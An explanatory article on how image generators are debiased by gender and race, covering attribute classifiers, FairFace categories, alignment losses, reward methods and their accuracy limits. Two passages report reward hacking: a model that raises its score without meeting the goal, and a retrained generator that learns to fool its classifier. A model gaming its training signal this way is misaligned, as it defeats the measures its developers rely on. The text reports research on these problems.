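# Attribute classifiers and demographic categories in the debiasing of image generators

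## Why retraining an image generator for diversity requires demographic labels

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify whether the doctor is a man or a woman, young or old, light-skinned or dark-skinned. The generator fills in these details, and over many pictures it does so very unevenly. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of openly downloadable generators, and found that 76.4% of them showed men. Women have historically dominated ten of those occupations. For instance, women make up 82% of American social workers, but 22% of the social workers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew.

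One way researchers have tried to correct such skews is to retrain the generator until the people in its images match a chosen mix of genders, races or skin tones. This requires a way to tell which group a generated face belongs to.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models. Their developers start with a large collection of captioned pictures, usually from the web, and add random noise to each picture in small steps, typically a thousand, until only noise remains. They then train a neural network to reverse this process by having it predict the noise in a noisy picture and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error.

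To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, needed only about 20 steps with a fast sampling procedure. Different static gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield any number of doctors. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers, which the noise-predicting network takes as an extra input at every step.

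Guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The user chooses a number w, the guidance scale, and the program aims at pictures x with probability proportional to

p(x) · p(y | x)^w

where p(x) is how likely the picture is with no prompt at all and p(y | x) is how well it fits the prompt y.

The skew in "a photo of a doctor" can arise at several points along this route. Much of it comes from the training pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million people in a web collection of the kind used to train such models. A linear fit based on co-occurrences in the pictures and captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on that collection. The text encoder can add to the skew if its numbers for "doctor" lie close to its numbers for male words, because the network then gets a male-leaning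 instruction. The network can also exaggerate the skew it learned from the training data. A survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cites a case in which women were 25% of the engineers in the training set but about 10% of those in the output.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that guidance exaggerates the imbalance further. The formula explains why. Suppose a model with no prompt draws men and women equally often, and every picture of a man fits "a doctor" 1.5 times as well as every picture of a woman. At w = 1, the formula gives 60% men. At w = 7.5, the setting that Gupta and Brown used, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.5 to the power 7.5, or about 21, and the share of men rises to about 95%. Real samplers only approximate the formula,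 but Kim and colleagues observed the same drift towards the majority in working models.

### One hundred doctors

Debiasing a generator involves choosing how often a trait should appear in its images and then adjusting the model to match. The trait, called the sensitive attribute, may be gender, race, age or skin tone. A category scheme divides the attribute into a fixed list of groups, such as man and woman, or the seven race groups in FairFace, a dataset of labelled face photographs. The target distribution sets each group's share of the images. An attribute classifier is a model that takes an image of a face and returns a probability for each group, such as 0.9 for woman and 0.1 for man.

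Researchers have not agreed on a target. Smith and colleagues found that some studies aim for equal shares regardless of the labour market, while others aim to match real-world statistics. In 100 pictures of surgeons, equal shares would mean 50 women, while the American figures that Gupta and Brown use would mean 22. The real-world figure can also be hard to determine. "Cleaner" matches two American job categories, janitors (about 29% female) and housekeepers (about 89% female), so Gupta and Brown used an average of 46%. Shen and colleagues let the user choose the target, and in one experiment they aimed for 75% young people and 25% old.

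Now take 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" and a target of half women. The image files hold pixels and nothing else. No field in them records a gender, and the prompt did not mention one. Until someone or something goes through the pictures and marks each face, there is no count, and so no shortfall to report. Kim and colleagues write the quantity as

Bias(a) = Q(a) − T(a)

where T(a) is the target share of group a and Q(a) is the share among the generated images. They define Q(a) through a function g that assigns every image to a group. Take away g and Q has no value. If g finds 20 women among the 100 doctors, the bias for women is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and thirty pictures are on the wrong side.

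The correction needs more than that total because retraining works through individual pictures. For each one, the training program must determine whether to leave the face alone or push it towards another category, and which one. A count of thirty missing women would not identify which thirty of the eighty men to change, or prevent the program from changing some of the twenty women.

The direction of a generator's gender skew also can't be assumed in advance. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) ran a similar count in *Beyond the Prompt*, with 100 images for each combination of hospital job, prompt wording and generator. Averaged over the wordings, surgeons were 92% to 100% male in five of the six generators but 23% male in the sixth, FLUX.1-dev. A correction designed for the other five would have made FLUX.1-dev's imbalance worse.

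Vandewiele and colleagues sorted their 15,000 images by eye. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, an off-the-shelf face classifier, and one of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the classifier on 48. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used a general model that answers questions about pictures. Their study also shows that labelling determines which images are counted when calculating gender shares. They dropped images with no person, an unclear gender or a mixed group, which removed more than 900,000 of some 3.2 million. For each prompt, they calculated the female share by dividing the number of images labelled female by the number labelled either female or male.

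People can label the images for an audit, but they could hardly keep up with retraining. In their gender experiment, Shen and colleagues generated 24 images at a time, 10,000 times, for a total of 240,000 images in about 48 hours. Each image needed a label before the next adjustment to the model, so they used a classifier.

### Rewriting, steering and retraining

Prompt rewriting leaves the model unchanged. A layer in front of the generator turns "a doctor" into "a female doctor" some of the time, or appends an instruction about fairness. This works with commercial systems whose weights are private, and it needs no classifier because the added word names the group. But it gives less control than changing the model. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, report that fairness instructions have overshot in some tests. Small changes in wording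 can also have large side effects. In FLUX.1-dev, Vandewiele and colleagues got 5% male surgeons from "a beautiful portrait" and 67% from "a corporate portrait".

Other methods steer each image during generation. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) first compute how the network's internal signals differ between contrasting prompts. When a prompt leaves the attribute unspecified, they remove any existing signal of it and insert the one they want. Because the weights don't change, whoever runs the model must apply the steering every time.

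Training-level debiasing changes the generator itself, so that the plain prompt "a photo of a doctor" produces a different mix of people. The change may be to the main network, the text encoder, or only a few prompt tokens, which are strings of numbers that the system places before the user's words. Authors disagree about whether optimised tokens belong in this category, because they leave the generator's own weights unchanged, but they are trained in advance and raise the same question about labels. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, they were nearly as effective as larger changes. The gap between the shares of men and women, averaged over 50 test occupations, was 0.67 for the original Stable Diffusion, 0.56 with a fairness instruction in the prompt, 0.24 with five optimised tokens and 0.23 with a retrained text encoder. All four figures depend on a gender classifier, though not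 the one used in training.

Kim and colleagues found that a debiased model drifts away from its target when the user changes the guidance scale from the value used for debiasing.

### Where the labels come in

A label can get into these methods by four routes.

- A classifier can sit inside the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The classifier judges each generated face, and the loss grows when the verdict differs from the category which that face should have. The distributional alignment loss of Shen and colleagues is of this type.
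- A label can act as a reward. A classifier scores finished pictures, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Wan and colleagues found that earlier work of this kind mostly rewarded image quality and fit to the prompt, and that few researchers had tried it against social bias. They also warn of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score stands for.
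- The images themselves can carry labels. ITI-GEN, a method that optimises prompt tokens, uses reference pictures already sorted by group. Other researchers have retrained a generator on pictures that a second generator made from prompts naming an ethnicity, a gender, an age and a profession. In that case the wording of the prompt supplies the label.
- A text description can stand in for a label. Someone writes "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the method uses the difference between the two as its direction of change.

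The last route usually relies on CLIP or one of its successors. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on captioned images to place a picture and a fitting caption near each other in a shared space. To use it as a classifier, a researcher places a face in that space along with a sentence for each category and takes the category of the nearest sentence as the label. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tests CLIP against two dedicated face classifiers, DeepFace and a FairFace model, and chooses the FairFace model. Nobody has to annotate faces for CLIP, but what it labels "a woman" still depends on how the people who wrote the captions described the pictures.

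*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) compares its own method with thirteen others. All but one of the fourteen start with some information about the attribute, whether labels, reference pictures, a trained classifier or text. The exception sorts a model's outputs into clusters and evens them out. The user can set proportions only for the clusters that happen to emerge, and somebody still has to look at them to know whether they separate men from women or, say, one hairstyle from another.

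All these labels describe perceived attributes, the categories that an observer or a classifier assigns from appearance. These can differ from self-identified attributes, the categories people give for themselves. For photographs of real people, Girrbach and colleagues consider it good practice to ask the person. A generated doctor cannot be asked and, as Wan and colleagues point out, has no inner identity that a label could get wrong. However, the classifier was trained mostly on faces of real people, whose own identities may differ from their labels. Observers also disagree about perceived attributes. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label race or ethnicity in 648 of the web images, their agreement was 0.654 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between people and the automatic classifier was almost the same, at 0.638.

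Shen and colleagues acknowledge that, in a method like theirs, classifiers trained on face photographs end up defining the groups, and that this may marginalise people with atypical features. In their race experiment, the definitions came from annotators who looked at photographs of strangers and picked a race for each. Those choices became the labels in the FairFace dataset. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and used it to classify the generator's output, 32 images at a time. They used the results as a training signal to alter the generator's text encoder, which changed the faces generated for prompts such as "a photo of the face of a cardiologist".

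## How a classifier's predictions become a training signal

To retrain a generator, a program has to combine an attribute classifier's predictions into a single number that shrinks as the mix of people in the images approaches the target distribution. It also has to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects that number. The distributional alignment loss of Shen and colleagues assigns every image in a batch a target category and penalises any mismatch between that category and the classifier's prediction. The training program then works backwards through the generator to calculate how each weight affects the penalty.

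### Matching images to targets

A training step starts with a prompt and N images that the current model makes from it. A face detector locates the faces in each image, and the program crops the largest one. The classifier h takes the crop and returns a vector p, with one probability for each of K categories. The alignment loss excludes images in which the detector finds no face.

The program then draws N categories at random from the target distribution. With a target of half women, this amounts to tossing a coin N times and writing "female" for each head. Each drawn category becomes a vector u with a 1 for that category and 0 elsewhere. The program looks for the pairing σ of images and categories with the smallest total distance:

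σ* = argmin_σ Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − u_σ(i)‖

Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, after Gaspard Monge's 1781 work on moving earth with the least effort. Here, the effort is how much the classifier's probabilities must change for the batch to match the drawn categories.

A single round of coin tosses may come out lopsided, so Shen and colleagues average the result over all possible draws:

qᵢ = E[u_σ*(i)]

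The entries of qᵢ are the chances that image i ends up with each category. The category with the largest chance becomes the image's target yᵢ, and the chance itself becomes the confidence cᵢ. With few categories the program can calculate these chances exactly, and with more it approximates them from a sample of draws. The loss is then

L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] · CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The term 1[cᵢ ≥ C] is 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold C and 0 if it doesn't, so uncertain targets add nothing to the loss. CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target category. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

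### A batch of four

Suppose that a batch contains four images of doctors, the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 of being female, and the target is half women. Four coin tosses can produce from zero to four "female" categories. The pairing that best matches the classifier's predictions gives these categories to the images with the highest probabilities, so one category goes to the top image, two go to the top two, and so on.

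The image with a score of 0.40 therefore has a 15/16 chance of getting a female target, because it gets one unless all four tosses come up male. The image with a score of 0.05 gets a female target only if all four come up female.

| P(female) from the classifier | Chance of a female target | Target | Confidence | Signal at C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15/16 | female | 0.94 | pushed towards female |
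| 0.20 | 11/16 | female | 0.69 | none |
| 0.10 | 5/16 | male | 0.69 | none |
| 0.05 | 1/16 | male | 0.94 | kept male |

The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the top image and 0.05 for the bottom one, so the loss for the batch is (0.92 + 0.05)/4, or about 0.24. Nearly all of the loss comes from the top image, which has the only face that has to change.

If Shen and colleagues had fixed the targets at exactly two women and two men, they would have pushed the image scored 0.20 towards female and the one scored 0.10 towards male, although the classifier barely distinguishes them. Fixed targets would also have been stricter than the target distribution, because a perfectly balanced generator produces exactly two women in only 6 out of 16 batches of four on average.

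The gender experiment uses batches of 24. By the same arithmetic, the ten images with the highest female scores get a female target, the ten with the lowest get a male target, and the four in the middle get none, however many women are in the batch. If only five images show women, the loss pushes the five men with the highest female scores towards looking like women.

The ranking comes entirely from the classifier. With two categories, only the order of the scores affects the targets, so scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would have produced the same table of targets. Suppose the classifier is wrong about the image scored 0.05, which actually shows a woman. Nothing else in the calculation can correct the mistake. She gets a male target with a confidence of 0.94, and any change to her face that makes the classifier rate it as even more male lowers the loss.

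### Protecting the rest of the picture

A generator could satisfy the alignment loss by drawing the same woman every time or by ruining the picture. Shen and colleagues add two terms to discourage this. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and have it generate an image oᵢ from the same prompt and the same starting noise as each new image xᵢ. The first term penalises differences between the two:

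L_img = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1 − cos(CLIP(xᵢ), CLIP(oᵢ))) + (1 − cos(DINO(xᵢ), DINO(oᵢ)))]

CLIP, the picture-and-text model described above, and DINO, a model trained only on pictures, each turn an image into a list of numbers. The cosine between two lists measures how similar they are. Shen and colleagues caution that both models can themselves be biased.

The other term keeps faces realistic. It compares each generated face fᵢ with a set of photographs of real faces and penalises its distance from the closest one:

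L_face = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − max_F cos(e(fᵢ), e(F))]

where e is a face-recognition network and F runs over the real faces. (The published formula has "min" instead of "max", but the accompanying text describes the closest face.) The real faces come from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, or from FairFace. The dataset that defines the categories therefore also sets the standard for what a realistic face looks like.

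The complete loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

The weight λ_img for each image also depends on the classifier's prediction for the original. If the classifier already puts the original in the target category, the weight is high and the image should hardly change. Otherwise, the weight is lower for the background and lowest for the face. In the gender experiment these weights were 8, 1.6 and 0.32, so the penalty for altering a face that was supposed to change gender was 25 times lower than for altering an image that already matched its target. In the race experiment they were 6, 3.6 and 1.08, so the penalty for altering a face that was supposed to change race was more than three times as high as the corresponding penalty in the gender experiment.

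### Tracing the error back through the generator

To reduce the loss, the program uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the classifier, the cropped face, the image decoder and every denoising step. The gradient from the classifier indicates which changes to the pixels would raise the probability of the target category. The classifier therefore determines both which faces should change and which changes reduce the loss.

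The denoising steps make this calculation difficult because each one takes the output of the previous one as its input. In the exact gradient, the contribution of step t has the form

A_t · B_t · ∂ε_t/∂θ

where ε_t is the noise prediction at that step, θ stands for the weights, A_t is a constant from the noise schedule, and B_t is a product of derivatives from all the steps between t and the finished image. B_t grows exponentially for the noisiest steps, which drown out the others and make the gradient erratic. Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on a simple task, in which a learned prompt had to reproduce one fixed image, and after 1,000 iterations the loss had not fallen.

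Their solution is to set A_t to 1 and to replace B_t with the identity matrix, which leaves

−Σ_t ∂ε_t/∂θ

This treats the input to each step as fixed and counts every step's direct contribution equally. The result is no longer the true gradient, but it steadily reduced the loss on the same task.

### What the training achieved

Shen and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, with the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". In the main experiments they left the original text encoder unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, a technique known as LoRA. The gender classifier was trained on CelebA and the race classifier on FairFace, whose race groups they merged into four: Asian, Black, Indian and WMELH, which combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino/Hispanic faces. For the joint experiment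 they trained one classifier on FairFace for both gender and race.

They trained separate classifiers for the evaluation. For each test occupation they generated 60 images to measure gender, 80 for race and 160 for the eight combinations of the two, and calculated the average difference in share between every pair of groups:

bias = [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} |freq(i) − freq(j)|

The table gives the average over the 50 occupations.

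| Trained on | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap across gender-race combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race jointly | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

With two groups, a gap of 0.67 means the larger group makes up 83.5% of the images and the smaller 16.5%, while a gap of 0.23 means a split of 61.5% to 38.5%. The gap is the same whichever group is larger, so an occupation whose images show 83.5% women scores the same as one whose images show 83.5% men.

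The columns are not directly comparable because the maximum gap depends on the number of groups. If every image showed the same group, the gap would be 1 for gender, 0.5 for the four race groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations. The original race gap of 0.42 is therefore close to its maximum. If one race group is overrepresented and the other three are equally common, a gap of 0.42 means that group appears in 88% of images and each of the others in 4%. A gap of 0.12 means 43% for that group and 19% for each of the others. On the same assumption, when the gap for the eight combinations falls from 0.21 to 0.06, the share of the most common combination falls from 86% of images to about a third.

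Even a perfectly balanced generator wouldn't score 0 on average, because chance alone produces a gender gap of about 0.10 in 60 images and a gap of about 0.03 for eight combinations in 160 images. In the joint experiment, the gender gap for cardiologists rose from 0 to 0.10, which may just be noise. The race gap for senators fell only from 0.49 to 0.33, so a substantial imbalance remained.

Training on race alone raised the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.74, which means the larger group's share rose from 83.5% to 87%. The rise is small compared with the variation between occupations, but the training signal from the race classifier did not penalize it. Similarly, joint training on gender and race lowered the share of old people from 20.2% to 14.7%. When Shen and colleagues added an age classifier and a target of 25%, the share was 24.8%. They aligned age separately within each combination of gender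 and race, because otherwise the model could have met all the targets by drawing young white women and old black men.

The joint model had a smaller gender gap than the model trained on gender alone, but the two experiments used different classifiers, batch sizes and thresholds, so it is unclear how much joint training contributed to the smaller gap.

The effect extended to other prompts but was weaker. For 40 captions from a web collection, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the race gap only from 0.39 to 0.30. For "A beautiful painting of woman", the retrained model produced more Asian women than the original but no more Black or Indian women. In images of two people, the gaps across all the faces shrank, although training had used only the largest face in each image.

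Shen and colleagues also retrained the text encoder and the main network together, which reduced the gender gap further, to 0.17. However, they advise against changing the main network, partly because it became better at producing images that fool the classifier. Evaluating the images with a separate classifier gives some protection against this, but not against errors that both classifiers share.

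### Rewarding whole categories

Reinforcement learning needs only the classifier's output, whereas backpropagation requires access to the classifier's internals. In a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, the generator produces several images for a prompt, each image receives a reward, and training makes the images with above-average rewards more likely.

*HoloFair* (2026) adapts this to demographic targets. A classifier assigns each image to a category k, and the method calculates a base reward for the category from a logarithmic ratio that reflects the current distribution. It then subtracts the average over all the categories of that attribute:

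r_fair(k) = r_base(k) − mean of r_base over all categories

The method limits the reward to a fixed range, and the reward is 0 when the distribution is balanced. With several attributes, the method sums their weighted rewards. The main experiments use equal shares as the target, but the formula also works with other targets, and the categories could be skin tones instead.

For a given attribute, this reward is the same for every image with the same label, regardless of the classifier's confidence. An image of a man that is misclassified as a woman gets the full reward for a woman. The matching in the alignment loss, by contrast, singles out the faces that would be easiest to change.

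Rewards of this kind don't always bring a generator close to the target. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares its own method with two GRPO-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A FairFace classifier labelled 59% of the faces from one version and 48% from the other as White, and 5% and 8% as Indian. Equal shares among the five groups would be 20% each. The paper also reports that the original model was already close to gender balance on the prompts tested, so the gap of 0.67 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not hold for newer generators.

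### Preferring one set of images to another

In preference training, a common way to improve generators, people or programs compare two outputs, and training makes the better one more likely. But gender imbalance appears only in a set of images, since a single picture of a male doctor is neither better nor worse than one of a female doctor. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) therefore compares sets of images.

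Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 prompts that mention no gender or race, such as one about a botanist cataloguing plants. For the losing set, SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated 100 images from each prompt as written. For the winning set, they added identity words to the prompt, as in "Asian male engineer", and generated ten images from each version. They added these words because they could not rely on the original prompts to produce balanced sets. SDXL drew 6 women in 100 images of doctors and none in 100 images of engineers.

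The group labels in PopAlign come from words that Li and colleagues put into the prompts. A classifier and a face detector then check whether the images match those words, and the researchers drop the sets that fail. Many pictures of astronauts failed because a helmet hid the face. The researchers also took their vocabulary from the classifier, using "male", "female" and the six race terms it recognises, with white, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic as separate categories.

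Training pairs every image with the neutral prompt, whichever prompt produced it, and maximises

log σ(γ · β · [log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)) − μ])

Here π_θ(x) and π_ref(x) are the probabilities that the retrained and original models give to an image x. The sign γ is +1 for images from the winning set and −1 for those from the losing set. μ is an average over the batch, β sets the strength, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For diffusion models, the program applies the formula to individual denoising steps.

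The formula doesn't use the gender of the person in an image, only whether the image came from the winning or losing set. In the doctors example, the losing set has 94 men and 6 women, so training lowers the probability of pictures of men far more often than that of pictures of women. The winning set contains both in planned proportions, so training raises the probability of both, and the net effect favours women.

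The losing set also matters because training on the winning examples alone can damage unrelated outputs. In a toy experiment with three bell curves, Li and colleagues wanted to balance two and leave an unrelated third intact. Ordinary training on the winning examples balanced the two but wiped out the third, whereas PopAlign preserved it. With SDXL, ordinary training narrowed the gaps less than PopAlign did and lowered most of the image-quality scores.

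PopAlign measures imbalance as the distance between the ideal distribution and the classifier's average probabilities. This distance fell from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. For two gender groups with an ideal of half each, the drop corresponds to the larger group shrinking from about 79% to 63%. These figures come from DeepFace, the only face classifier that Li and colleagues list among their tools, so they probably also used it to check the training images. If so, part of the improvement may reflect how DeepFace in particular assigns people to categories. In a separate check, three human raters compared each pair of five-image sets and generally found PopAlign's sets fairer.

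Li and colleagues treat every prompt without an explicit identity as neutral, and they acknowledge that people may disagree with this. Their example is "the president of the United States in the 1800s", for which a woman would be historically wrong, and they avoided such prompts. A classifier can be used to count the women among the generated presidents, but not to decide whether the count should be balanced.

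### Labels inherited from another classifier

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, steer each batch of images during generation and leave the generator's weights alone. Their method still involves training, but only of a very small classifier that reads the generator's internal signals. At each denoising step it takes the signals from the middle layer of the network, which they call h-space, and predicts the category of the unfinished face. The program adds up the predictions for the batch, compares the total with the target distribution, and adjusts the signals to reduce the difference:

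h ← h − γ · ∇L(p̂, p_ref)

where p̂ is the predicted distribution, p_ref the target and γ the strength of the steering.

In one experiment, they sorted female faces into four groups by distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary and steered them all towards male. The faces near the boundary changed easily and looked natural, while those far away came out distorted. This supports the idea behind Shen and colleagues' matching. Steering the batch as a whole, like optimal transport, mostly changes the category of faces near the boundary.

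The small classifiers need labelled examples, and Parihar and colleagues got most of the labels from other models. For gender and race, they started with CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and used CLIP to measure how well each portrait matched the words "a male" or "a black person". The small classifier learned from the 1,000 best matches as positive examples and the 1,000 worst as negative ones. For eyeglasses, they used the dataset's own labels because CLIP was too inaccurate.

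CLIP, which had itself learned from captions, labelled the portraits, and the small classifier learned to reproduce those labels from the generator's signals. The classifier was trained only on the clearest cases by CLIP's standards, without the 28,000 portraits in between, but during generation it largely has to sort faces near the boundary.

Classifiers are less reliable on race than on gender. *Embedding Arithmetic* reports that CLIP and a FairFace model both classified gender perfectly in a test on images, but CLIP had trouble with race, and the FairFace model was right about race roughly 93% of the time. CelebA-HQ has no race labels, so Parihar and colleagues also used CLIP to label race in their reference images. They measured the results with a different network, but it presumably learned race from CLIP's labels as well. An error shared by both sets of labels would not show up in the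 score.

In another experiment, with four race groups, a FairFace classifier labeled the portraits. The small classifier therefore learned from the labels of FairFace, which had itself learned from crowd workers' labels. The paper reports that the method succeeded, but the published results for this experiment repeat, row by row, another table's figures for different methods and attributes, so these results can't support the claim.

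The small gender classifier trained on CelebA-HQ didn't work for Stable Diffusion, because the generator's images differ too much from celebrity portraits. Parihar and colleagues replaced it with one trained on 10,000 images that Stable Diffusion had made from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The labels come from the prompts, as in PopAlign, so the images Stable Diffusion generates for each word define the groups. With this classifier, the gender imbalance in images of doctors fell from 0.355 to 0.015 on the same kind of measure that PopAlign uses, which means the larger group's share fell from about 75% to 51%.

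Some newer steering methods still depend on a classifier trained on the attribute. d'Audiffret and colleagues list two from 2026, though their own method uses pairs of text prompts instead. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) relies on an image classifier and uses the same four merged race groups as Shen and colleagues. It sets joint targets by multiplying the separate shares for gender, race and age, which assumes that the attributes are independent.

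### Generators in commercial use

In all these experiments, the researchers had access to the models' weights or internal signals. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) notes that Shen and colleagues' method requires retraining the model or its prompt tokens, which is impossible for someone who can only request images. For most commercial generators, only the developer could train the model this way.

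It is not established which classifiers or category schemes, if any, the developers of deployed generators used in training in 2025 and 2026. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin tone in the output of two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Outside audits like this can measure who appears in the pictures but can't determine how the developers trained the system, because a balanced result could come from retraining with a classifier, a different selection of training pictures or hidden changes to the prompt. Developers would be more likely to describe their training labels in system cards or technical reports than in academic papers, so a lack of such details there would not show that the companies have kept them secret.

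## Race labels: FairFace's seven groups and how debiasing papers merge them

Most race classifiers in these debiasing experiments were trained on the FairFace dataset. Researchers usually start with its seven race groups when deciding which groups a generator should depict equally often, but few keep all seven.

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* because most face datasets of the time consisted largely of White faces. They report that most commercial face-analysis services had stopped offering a race classifier after embarrassing failures, such as Google Photos recognising African American faces as gorillas. Researchers who want to label race automatically therefore have few alternatives to a public dataset.

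### Choosing the groups and labelling the faces

Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarities. They started with six groups from the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. Latino is often considered an ethnicity, but they treated it as a race that people can judge from a face. They then separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because, in their view, these groups "look clearly distinct". While collecting photographs, they found very few Pacific Islanders and Native Americans and dropped both groups. This left White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

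Because of that last step, a target distribution based on FairFace has no share for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. If a generator draws a Samoan nurse, the classifier still divides its probability among the seven groups, and the training program counts her as a member of one of them.

The photographs come mainly from a large public collection of Flickr pictures, with some from Twitter and online newspapers. Kärkkäinen and Joo first labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling the United States and Europe, so the faces added after that come from other parts of the world.

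Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers looked at the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if the new workers didn't agree either. They still found the labels noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it on the same faces, and rechecked by hand every face for which the model's label differed from the workers' label. This catches careless answers but not mistakes the workers made consistently, because the model would have learned those too.

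The two-out-of-three rule can also give a definite label to a face that workers disagree about. Suppose 40% of workers would call a face Latino, 30% White and 30% Middle Eastern. If the second round uses the same rule as the first, the face has a 43% chance of being labeled Latino, a 26% chance each of being labeled White or Middle Eastern, and a 5% chance of being left out. The final label does not show how close the vote was. A classifier trained on many such faces learns from labels that could easily have been different.

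Kärkkäinen and Joo considered using skin colour instead, as two other datasets had done. A program can compute it without human judgement, but they gave three reasons against it. Lighting strongly affects the measurement. Skin colour also varies widely within each group, and even in the same person over time. Their most important reason was that race has many dimensions and skin colour is only one of them. When they measured skin colour in their dataset, the values for East Asian and White faces overlapped too much to separate the two groups. The version published in 2021 acknowledges that annotators judge race subjectively, and it reports skin colour alongside race. Their argument shows that skin colour is a poor substitute for race, but not that race is the better attribute to balance in a generator.

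### How accurately a classifier recognises the seven groups

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace and tested how well the labels carried over to three sets of photographs from other sources: 5,000 faces from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela; 8,000 from news media; and 8,000 from pictures of protests and other crowds. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these faces too, so the figures measure how often the classifier agreed with observers, not how often it matched the way people describe themselves.

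| Group | Tweets | News media | Protests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89.9% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Black | 69.5% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 70.5% | 88.6% | 70.2% | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.3% | 70.4% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Indian | 49.2% | 69.1% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 46.5% | 15.2% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 30.5% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 24.7% |

The classifier correctly labelled about nine in ten White faces but only one in four Latino faces. Guessing at random among the seven groups would be right 14% of the time.

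The classifier's accuracy was 81.5% across all faces, but that figure depends on how common each group is in the test sets. The average falls to 64% if every group counts equally. The 64% figure is more relevant to debiasing, because training a generator towards equal shares requires a classifier that recognises every group, not just the largest.

FairFace was still a clear improvement on earlier datasets. On the same tests, a classifier trained on UTKFace, a dataset of web photographs, classified 70% of Black faces as Black, and one trained on the newspaper-based dataset LFWA+ did so for 40%. The FairFace classifier was much more accurate on gender (95.7%) than on race, but it chose the right age band for only 53.6% of faces.

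More data helped with some groups but not all. Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained on 9,000 and 18,000 faces. From the smallest training set to the full one, accuracy on Middle Eastern faces rose from 54% to 74%, while accuracy on Latino faces fell from 28% to 25%. These are single comparisons, but they suggest that a larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't fix the low accuracy on Latino faces. Either Latino faces have too little in common for a classifier to learn, or observers apply the label too inconsistently.

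Confusion with East Asian faces explains many of the errors on Southeast Asian faces. When the two groups were combined into one Asian group, these confusions no longer counted as errors, and accuracy was 88.3%, higher than for either group separately.

### Seven groups become four, five or three

Kärkkäinen and Joo themselves merged groups when they compared FairFace with older datasets, which recognised only White, Black, Asian and Indian. Shen and colleagues did so for a different reason. They planned to use all the FairFace groups but settled on WMELH, Asian, Black and Indian because their classifiers struggled to tell some of the original groups apart. (They write that FairFace has eight race categories, but the groups they list add up to seven.)

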